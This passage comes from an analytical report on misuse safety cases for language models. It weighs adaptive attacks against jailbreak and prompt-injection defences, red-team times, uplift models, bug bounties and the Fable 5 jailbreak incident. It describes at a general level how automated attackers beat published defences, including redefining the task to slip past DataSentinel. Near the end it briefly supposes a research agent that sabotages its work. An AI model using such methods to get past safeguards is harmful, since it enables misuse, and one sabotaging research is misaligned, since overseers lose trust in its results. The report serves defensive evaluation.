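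In all four cases, the strongest attack lost a smaller share of its effectiveness than the average attack did, so the improvement that matters to a safety case is smaller than the headline figure. The rows cannot be compared with each other because each team chose its own attacks, and MAGIC's row would look worse if it included X-Teaming.

These experiments are good evidence for relative claims. A developer could use them to argue that a defender trained with AdvGame is harder to jailbreak than the same model without it, or to choose between two training methods. But claim C2.3 in the example safety case requires an absolute figure, and the best available attack may be one that none of these teams ran. The rates in the table's fourth column are lower bounds even for the attacks listed. Paulus and colleagues ran GCG with its default settings, so an attacker with the model's weights could expect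 a success rate of at least 25.3% from it, and a longer search might do better.

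## Adaptive attacks and expert red-teaming

Tests of co-trained models have mostly used published attack programs, often with default settings. Someone who wants dangerous help can instead study a particular defence and design an attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack. Most published defences for language models have done badly against adaptive attacks, including some that had earlier looked almost perfect.

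### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attacker:

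1. GCG, the search for character strings that needs the target's weights.
2. A language model that learns by reinforcement. It proposes an attack, sees the target's response and a score, and gets five tries per session.
3. An evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks so far, with up to 800 queries to the target.
4. More than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

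The team put more effort into existing methods and adapted them. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work and gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

The table covers the eight defences tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles messages, files and bookings while an attacker plants instructions in the text it reads. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last row, where the defence, MetaSecAlign, is itself a retrained version of Llama 3.3. The median is over only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

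| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the agent should trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 |
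| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% | 37 |

PIGuard held up best, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The original teams were not wrong about the attacks they had run. Their results were maxima over a small set of attackers. If $Y$ is that set and $Y'$ is a larger set that contains it, then for any defender $x$

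$$\max_{y \in Y} u(x,y) \ \le\ \max_{y \in Y'} u(x,y).$$

Adding attackers can therefore only raise the measured success rate, and the table shows how large the rise can be. It can be large even when there is no special defence to overfit. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

The study has two limitations as evidence for a misuse safety case. First, ten of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection, and only two covered jailbreak defences. Those two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed on 98% and 100% of HarmBench requests, but they are a small sample. Second, Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and deliberately did not study how much effort that takes. The query counts are still informative about effort, because a typical successful search needed only a few dozen queries.

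Newer models resist fixed attacks much better than older ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models check every apparent success. Fixed attacks, which disguise a request in a set way, had almost stopped working. Most of the models' remaining failures came from attacks that adjust to the model's replies.

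### Defences trained on attacks

Three of the 12 defences train a model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. The fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, according to its developers, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

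MetaSecAlign's training made attacks somewhat harder. The search needed a median of 14 queries to break the ordinary Llama 3.3 model and 37 to break MetaSecAlign. A developer could truthfully say that the training more than doubled the number of queries needed for a successful attack, but such an attack still typically took only a few dozen.

These three defences train on attacks that heuristics or optimisation programs produced, whereas Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame train against an attacker that keeps learning. Nasr and colleagues think this difference matters. They write that, in image recognition, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and only against the types of attack in that loop. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against attacker-defender training than against training on a fixed collection of attacks.

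The closest test of a game-theoretic defence is their attack on DataSentinel. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes the defence as the first game-theoretic method for detecting prompt injection. A detector model is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If it fails to do so, the system flags the text as containing instructions and blocks it. The developers treat training as a minimax problem, alternating between strengthening the injected prompts and retraining the detector, and they acknowledge that such problems are notoriously hard to solve exactly.

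The detector missed almost no injections from several existing attacks and at most 7% from the others. It also did well against three adaptive attacks designed by its developers. Nasr and colleagues then used their reinforcement-learning attacker to make the defended model perform a different task from the one it was given, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis. The attacker got past the detector in every case, and the model performed the substituted tasks with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

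The developers had tried adaptive attacks and still missed this one. They had stated that the detector works only if the injected prompt gets the model to do a different task from the intended one. The successful attack blurred that distinction by redefining the intended task. An attacker looking for moves that a game leaves out would naturally start near a stated limit like this.

Like the Go experiments, this attack shows why a stalled attacker is poor evidence of equilibrium. At first, all of the attacker's prompts scored badly against Data Sentinel. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

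### What a crowd finds

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's advantage came partly from its size, since each person had a separate chance to find a successful attack. The comparison slightly disadvantages the search, which had only one run per scenario.

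In one scenario with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. This rate averages over experts, beginners and people who kept resubmitting the same attack, so it is a poor measure of what the best competitor can do.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Nearly every defence fails eventually, so expert testers increasingly report how long that takes. They usually measure the working time that skilled red-teamers need to develop a universal jailbreak.

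The best-known comparison is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). AISI's red team tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times as much work. Both jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

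That increase does not apply to all systems or all requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that biological misuse requests took AISI's team about five hours, while other harmful requests took 10 minutes. AISI attributes differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable successor will be harder to jailbreak.

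Most red-teaming times published in 2026 concern hacking. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave AISI's interim results for Fable 5, the version on general release.

| System | Harm | Expert time | What the testers achieved | Source |
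|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a public method | AISI |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new method | AISI |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours | Hacking tips | The Star |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | A few hours | Answers to single questions | Anthropic |
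| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them | Anthropic |

These rows do not form a trend because they cover different harms and define success differently. AISI also warned that it was still adapting its methods to long tasks, so its times for Fable 5 do not measure how robust that system is compared with others.

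Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's hacking safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether AISI's results fit this expectation depends on what counts as a break. AISI broke the safeguards on single questions within hours, but had not achieved complete multi-step attacks after more than two days. Other testers mostly attacked Claude Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an attack strategy that made the model exploit a flaw in Firefox, but it found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed.

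Some developers report red-teaming effort in units other than expert hours. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Nobody has a good way to convert this into expert hours, and a developer's search for weaknesses to fix has a different purpose from a timed attack on the finished system.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak also reflects only part of the risk it creates. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks with four components: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can discover it. Expert hours are mainly evidence about the last component. On a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which leaves open whether less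 severe ones exist.

### From red-team sessions to a cost curve

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on how many harmful requests an attacker can get fulfilled over time, so a single time to first jailbreak is not enough. They propose the following procedure.

Experts on the harm first write a set of requests that covers the steps an attacker would need help with. If there are so many routes to the harm that this is difficult, the developer can choose requests that are especially easy to get past the safeguards, for example because they resemble innocent ones. If the red team fails on these, it would probably fail on the others too.

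The red team then tries to get the requests fulfilled. Its members can word a request however they like, split it into parts and start with the easiest one. They can use anything available to a novice attacker, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They submit what they extract, and a grader scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (help as good as the model would give without safeguards). These rules favour the red team, because a real novice would need the answers in a particular order and would not have a grader to point out wrong ones.

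A developer may have to do considerable work to give testers the resources attackers have. OpenAI gave AISI's team prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some guardrails, and access to the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that the team could test others separately. Most attackers would have less access than this, so the red team's failure to break a safeguard is more informative.

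The developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because a successful attack might delay a product launch.

Bans would interrupt the main test, so the system instead notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot try. If each new account takes three days, a red-teamer who would have been banned four times has 12 days added to their recorded time.

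Each red-teamer's result is an evasion cost curve, which plots requests fulfilled against time. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond the end of the test.

### The uplift model

The uplift model compares the harm expected with the safeguarded model against the harm expected with no model. It has two main ingredients besides the evasion curve. The time-cost curve $p(t)$ is the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time $t$ on an attempt. The willingness-to-pay distribution $f_T(t)$ describes how long novices are prepared to spend. If there are $a$ attempts a year and each success causes damage $D$, the added risk is

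$$U = aD \int_0^\infty \left[\,p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\,\right] f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $p_{\text{post}}$ is the time-cost curve with the safeguarded model and $p_{\text{none}}$ is the curve without any model. (The printed formula for the risk without a model uses the curve for the unsafeguarded one, which seems to be a slip.)

Experts estimate $p_{\text{none}}$, and also $p_{\text{pre}}$, the curve for a model without safeguards. The red-team results then give $p_{\text{post}}$. Suppose that a novice makes $Q$ requests a day to an unsafeguarded model, and that evading safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ days in total. Then

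$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In words, the novice makes the same progress as with an unsafeguarded model but arrives $E(r)$ days later.

This example uses only illustrative inputs to show how the parts fit together. Novices make 10 attempts a year. Six last 30 days, three last 90 and one lasts 180. The chance of success rises by 0.002 percentage points per day without a model and 0.01 with an unsafeguarded one. A novice with an unsafeguarded model makes two requests a day.

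In a hypothetical example, a red-teamer works for eight days to find a universal jailbreak for one set of safeguards and loses another three days to each of four bans. After those 20 days, every request goes through. Against a second set of safeguards, nobody finds a universal jailbreak, and each request takes one extra day of work. A novice who would get two answers a day without safeguards then gets two every three days, which is a third of the speed.

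| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | No model | No safeguards | 20 days up front | One day per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0.06% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 90 days | 3 | 0.18% | 0.90% | 0.70% | 0.30% |
| 180 days | 1 | 0.36% | 1.80% | 1.60% | 0.60% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | 0.0126 | 0.0630 | 0.0430 | 0.0210 |
| **Added by the model** | | | 0.0504 | 0.0304 | 0.0084 |

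If the threshold T corresponds to 0.02 extra successes a year, the second set of safeguards passes and the first does not. Both use up 20 days of a 30-day attempt. But an up-front delay hardly affects someone prepared to spend six months, whereas a delay on each request keeps adding up. This is why a universal jailbreak matters much more than one that works on a single request.

AISI's experts needed seven hours, or roughly one day, to find a universal jailbreak for the harder of its two systems. In the example, a one-day delay would lower the uplift from 0.0504 to 0.0494, removing only 2% of the added risk. A developer with a similar result would have to show that novices need far longer than experts, or that bans and quick repairs add most of the delay.

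### Where the curves can mislead

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unsafeguarded model. This assumption overstates the safeguards' effect when evasion takes very long. In the example, if evasion adds five days per request, the formula gives novices less than half the chance of success they would have with no model at all, so the uplift is negative, as if the model were preventing attacks. A real novice would stop using the model, so $p_{\text{post}}$ should never fall below $p_{\text{none}}$.

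Extrapolation is a larger problem. A misuse attempt in the safety case lasts at least two weeks, but the reported outside tests of Anthropic's hacking safeguards lasted from about 20 hours to several days. If a tester had the same chance of success in every hour, 20 hours without success would show, with 95% confidence, only that the average time to success is at least about 6.7 hours. Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because the chance of success may rise over time. The attacker trained against Data Sentinel made no progress at first and then improved quickly.

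Red-teamers may also be too few or too bored to find what a larger population would. The safety case requires a red team that is more competent on average than individual novices, which is sensible if novices work alone. But if one person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else, the red team should be compared with the most successful attacker in the whole population. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the best individual had a 75% success rate, while the crowd as a whole reached 100%. Clymer and colleagues address this problem by continuing to test after release and by letting the red team search the internet for other people's jailbreaks.

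Expert red-teamers differ from real attackers, and some of the differences make red-teaming overstate the risk. Experts are quicker than novices, and AISI notes that an answer can comply with a harmful request without being accurate or usable by a novice. But red-teaming may also understate the risk, because testers cannot try everything a criminal might do to get new accounts. The developer therefore has to judge whether the overall error is an overestimate or an underestimate, and defend that judgement for the particular harm.

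### Why a success rate is not a number of hours

The game value plus a bound on exploitability is an upper limit on the best attacker's average payoff in one exchange. If the payoff is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, this sum limits the success rate per attempt. The uplift model takes $E(r)$, a length of time, as an input, and one defence can be better than another on success rate but worse on $E(r)$.

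Exploitability assumes an attacker who already knows the best attack, whereas red-team hours mostly measure how long it takes to find it, so the two can rank defences differently. Suppose that every prompt gets a harmful answer from defence A 1% of the time, while defence B always fails on one obscure phrase and never on anything else. The best attacker succeeds on 1% of attempts against A and 100% against B, so A has the better bound. But a script making 1,000 attempts an hour would break A in about six minutes, on average, and might take months to find the phrase that breaks B.

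A success rate does give a minimum time under strong conditions. Suppose that every attempt, whatever happened before it, has at most a chance $q$ of success, and that an attacker can make at most $\lambda$ attempts an hour. Then the expected time to get $r$ harmful answers is at least

$$\frac{r}{q\lambda}.$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, someone typing 30 attempts an hour needs an average of 33 hours per answer, while a script making 10,000 attempts an hour needs six minutes. The same bound can therefore represent a serious obstacle or almost none, depending on the attempt rate, which the game does not include.

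The published theorems allow much larger values of $q$. Self-RedTeam's theorem, under its simplest scoring, allows one half, so an attacker might need only two attempts on average. Measured refusal rates also suggest that attackers need few attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were an independent attempt, the average number of attempts per success would rise from about 2.4 to 12. At one attempt a minute, this fivefold increase would add less than 10 minutes. The tests use a particular set of jailbreaks and cover the model without the classifiers around it.

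A true bound on the success rate of every possible attempt would still have one advantage over a measure of expert hours. A published universal jailbreak can cut everyone else's search time to almost nothing, but it could not push the success rate above the bound. To use the bound in the uplift model, a developer would need to show that it covers long conversations as well as single prompts. They would also need to know what share of the answers the judge labels harmful would count as fulfilled requests on the red team's scale.

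Most of all, they would need a limit on the number of attempts, which in practice comes from bans. Suppose $q$ is 0.1%, the system bans an account after detecting 10 failed attempts, and a new account takes three days to get. An attacker then needs about 1,000 attempts and 100 accounts for each harmful answer, which takes around 300 days. If the system detects only half of the failed attempts, the time falls to about 150 days, so the detection rate matters as much as the bound.

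## Bug bounties and evidence from deployment

A handful of experts working for a few days cannot try everything that a model's users will try over months. Developers get more hours of testing, from a wider range of people, by running bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for reports of working attacks. A bounty can continue after release, when the developer also starts to see what real attackers do.

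### How a jailbreak bounty works

The main bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI concern biological and chemical weapons, and the top reward goes to universal jailbreaks. The developer writes a short list of harmful questions, vets applicants, gives those it accepts access to the protected model, and pays for a method that gets the model to answer the questions.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why universal jailbreaks matter most. A novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the jailbreak must be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the jailbreak must work on the vast majority of questions, and the answers must be detailed and specific. The paper calls a jailbreak universal if it meets all three conditions. It tests Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that screen prompts and answers and are trained on synthetic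 examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic had a language model judge whether an answer was detailed enough by comparing it with answers from a version of the target without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more. This feedback, which a real attacker would not get, made the participants' task easier.

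OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got all ten questions answered from a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. An attacker could do almost as well with several prompts as with one, so the smaller prize was for a result closer to the real threat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and dropped the prize for several prompts. Both programmes allowed smaller awards for partial success.

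### What the programmes have found

For the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get ten questions answered, for a top reward of $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000, but no report got all ten questions answered.

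That zero depends on the threshold for success. Nine reports got passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. In later tests, Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of eight questions, a similar share. But when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report got more than five passing answers. They think the best reports mostly exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that happened to cover enough of the expected points.

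The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have shipped it. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires the tested safeguards to be a conservative proxy for the deployed ones. This prototype was stricter than deployable safeguards could be, so the 4,720 hours of testing are weak evidence about any released model.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over one week trying to get eight questions about chemical weapons answered, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

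*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested four later systems in the same way. The first screened prompts and answers separately. The others read each answer together with its prompt, which makes it harder to hide a harmful answer in code words.

| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found by the bounty |
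|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screening | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Joint screening | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Joint screening in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The production version cost far less to run than the others and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to establish the ranking. If it had been as easy to break as the first system, the red team would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

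Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This finding matters more for a safety case than the ranking does.

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025, when *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for other kinds of abuse. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The July announcement gives no figures for participants, hours or jailbreaks found, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders can therefore see how much OpenAI offers for a jailbreak, but they cannot tell from these announcements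 how hard one is to find.

### What "nothing found" means

Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour of effort. The chance of no finds in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. With 95% confidence, a reviewer can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves rates up to

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

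So 3,000 hours without a find are compatible with a rate of one find per 1,000 hours. The table applies the formula to three of Anthropic's tests. The last is the external bounty, reported by SecurityWeek, that preceded the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Test | Hours without a universal jailbreak | Highest rate that the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | About 4,720 | One find per 1,580 hours |
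| Production classifiers | About 1,740 | One find per 580 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, before release | Over 1,000 | One find per 330 hours |

Whether one find per 1,000 hours is acceptable depends on who is searching. A single person who spends 200 hours would have about an 18% chance of success. A crowd the size of the one in the public demonstration, which put in 3,700 hours within a week, would have about a 98% chance of at least one find. As with red teams, the crowd is usually the right comparison.

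### Why the rate is probably not constant

Finding a jailbreak takes learning, so a person's first hours are probably less likely to produce one than later hours. All four successes in the public demonstration came in the last two of its seven days, which would have had less than a 1% chance of happening if each success had been equally likely to fall on any day. Other things may have contributed, since participants had to pass the eight questions in order and Anthropic added cash prizes only on the third day. But the later systems fit the same pattern, with universal jailbreaks taking an average of 27 hours to find on the first and 100 hours on the second. In the prototype bounty, the average active participant spent about 26 hours in total, so many may have stopped before they were likely to find a jailbreak. The same 1,700 hours are a much harder test when ten people spend 170 hours each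 than when 100 people spend 17 hours each.

Participants also differ in skill. Sharma and colleagues recruited professors and experienced red-teamers, but also motivated newcomers. If only 150 of 3,000 unsuccessful hours came from people with the skill of a top red-teamer, the formula would rule out only rates above one find per 50 hours for that group, however many hours the newcomers added. The experts who broke the two-stage system are direct evidence that differences in skill matter.

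Bounties may also pay less than attackers would. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice attacker with up to $30,000 to spend, twice the top reward in Anthropic's first classifier bounty. An unscrupulous finder could have earned more by selling a jailbreak to that novice, and could then have sold it to others. OpenAI's $50,000 reward is more than one such buyer could pay, but not more than several could. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 programmes offered the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak, so later finders had less reason to report theirs. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

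Some finders will keep a jailbreak for themselves or post it online for the attention. Anthropic has allowed for this since May 2025 by also accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people spot on social media and forums. If a finder reports to the developer with probability $\rho$, the bound becomes

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{\rho T},$$

so if only half of finders report, the true rate could be twice as high as the simple formula suggests. Nobody knows $\rho$, and it may well be lowest for the people a safety case is about.

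Other errors make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The graders gave participants feedback that an attacker would lack, and in the public demonstration Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep attacking the same version. In deployment, a developer would have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers. These differences could easily outweigh the problems above for a novice working alone, but they matter much less for someone who buys a finished method of getting past the safeguards.

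### What changes after release

Claude Fable 5 shows that a clean pre-release record can miss ways past a model's safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, after the bounty in the table and tests by outside experts. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had reported a way past its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same and classed the jailbreak as minor.

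The Amazon method was not universal, so it did not contradict the bounty result. But a narrow jailbreak was enough to take the model off the market for almost three weeks, and the count of universal jailbreaks did not indicate this risk.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding, and it restored access on 1 July. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon described. In the Go experiments, defenders also learned to beat the attack they had just seen, but then lost to variations of it, so it would be more useful to measure how often people who know the old method succeed when they try to adapt it.

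Deployment also produces logs of requests from people who actually want dangerous help. A developer can use them to check whether the red team's list of requests was realistic and whether the uplift model assumes too few attempts. Neither a theorem nor a pre-release test can supply this evidence. Anthropic says in its safeguards plan that it runs more powerful classifiers on past traffic than on live requests. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Kovacs reported that Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

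A review of logs can find only the misuse that its classifiers recognise. Disguised answers are one of the two weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues found in the older classifiers, and an answer disguised well enough to pass the live classifier may also pass the later check. Finding no misuse in the logs is therefore better evidence that clumsy attackers have not succeeded than that skilled ones have not.

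### Three policies for responding in time

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues commits the developer to three policies for noticing and repairing broken safeguards:

1. Before release, the developer tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T.
2. After release, the testing continues without a break. The red team, which can include bounty participants, may spend months on the search, and may look for jailbreaks on the internet or buy them.
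3. If the tests forecast that risk will cross T, the developer corrects the deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

Under the second policy, jailbreaks from the bounty feed into the risk estimate. A new jailbreak lets the red team get more requests fulfilled in less time, the uplift model turns this into a higher estimate of risk, and a forecast above T triggers the third policy. AISI calls this a continuous signal of risk during deployment. The developer also makes smaller, routine repairs by adding jailbreaks from the bounty, the internet and its own output classifiers to the training data, and updating the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

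The one-month limit relies on Clymer and colleagues' simulation, in which risk takes about three months to cross T after a universal jailbreak appears. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse or when. A widely publicised jailbreak could well lead more people to attempt misuse, which would shorten the delay.

The three months also start when attackers get the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer learns of it. With one month set aside for the repair, the developer has two months to find out. Suppose bounty participants work 500 hours a month and would rediscover the jailbreak at a constant rate of one find per 1,000 hours. The probability that they would miss it for the whole two months is 37%. A low rate of finds is good news while no attacker has a jailbreak, but once one does, it means the bounty will be slow to reveal it. The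 developer then has to rely more on monitoring and market searches.

The Fable 5 repair took 18 days from the export controls to the end of June, inside the one-month limit, though a government order triggered it rather than a risk forecast. Anthropic has since set up a bounty for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic does not answer people who report flaws. The researcher had described several ways around the safeguards in July. This is one person's account, but a safety case could document how the developer handles such reports. Written policies are the only support for the one-month commitment in the example case, and a dated list of reports and repairs would be much better evidence.

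### Compared with an equilibrium claim

| | Equilibrium claim | Bounty and deployment record |
|---|---|---|
| Whose attacks are covered | Every attacker who keeps to the rules of the game, if training reached equilibrium | The people who tried, as far as the developer learned of their attacks |
| What is measured | The judge's scores for the model's answers | Hours, finds and their severity, for the whole system |
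| What makes it go stale | A change to the model | A change to the model or its safeguards, or a new attack method |
| Who can check it | Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can search every prompt to confirm the equilibrium | The developer, and outsiders with enough access to run their own tests |

In theory, the equilibrium claim covers far more than a bounty does, because it includes attacks that nobody has thought of, while a bounty samples only what a few hundred people thought of. In practice, the claim depends on whether the training attacker found the best attacks, and no published run has shown that. A bounty also covers things that the game leaves out, such as flaws in the software around the model. In the first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers, one apparent universal jailbreak was caused by an error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had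 flagged it.

A bug bounty also gives a rough estimate of how many hours it takes to find a vulnerability. This is closer to what the safety case needs than a bound on exploitability, which does not measure time.

A bounty result can lose its value overnight when somebody publishes a new technique, even if the developer has changed nothing. A true equilibrium's only lasting advantage is that the defender would already be safe against the technique, provided that the game allowed it and the judge scored it correctly. But developers change their systems constantly. Under the 24-hour repairs in the example safety case, the model that the theorem described would be replaced within a day, and the developer would have to argue again that its successor was at or near equilibrium. A continuing bounty tests whatever is deployed, although hours spent on earlier versions should count for less. OpenAI's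 bounty for GPT-5.5 lasted about three months from the opening of applications to the end of testing, after which only GPT-5.6 was in scope.

Game-theoretic results and bug bounty results are both hard to check. Anyone can read a proof and find a gap in it, but nobody can confirm that a particular model is at equilibrium. With a bounty, outsiders can verify a jailbreak by running it, but they have to trust a report that nobody found one, and the number of hours spent looking, which is itself an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calibrated their estimate with participants' own reports, which they say may have made the total too high. Government testers can check more than the public can because they get access. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely strong.

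## Assumptions a reviewer would have to accept

A proof that an equilibrium defender answers safely is several steps away from the conclusion that a deployed chatbot is hard to misuse. Besides the theorem's own premises about scoring, a reviewer who draws that conclusion has to accept six claims:

1. Training ended at or near a global equilibrium, and not merely at a point where neither model happened to be improving.
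2. The attackers allowed in the game include the real ones, who may use many turns, other languages, machine-optimised strings or methods that nobody has invented yet.
3. The judge's scores track real harm.
4. The model, its instructions and its sampling settings are the same in the game and in deployment.
5. The chance of success per attempt is low enough to stop attackers who can retry.
6. Attackers do not get better after release.

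### A precedent from debate

The nearest precedent concerns a different problem, keeping a capable AI agent honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company whose research agent might sabotage its work, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate: two models argue over a question, a model that imitates human judges decides who won, and both get rewards accordingly. Buhl and colleagues describe their sketch as the first to use theory about a training method, instead of test results, as its central evidence. It has four key claims:

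1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
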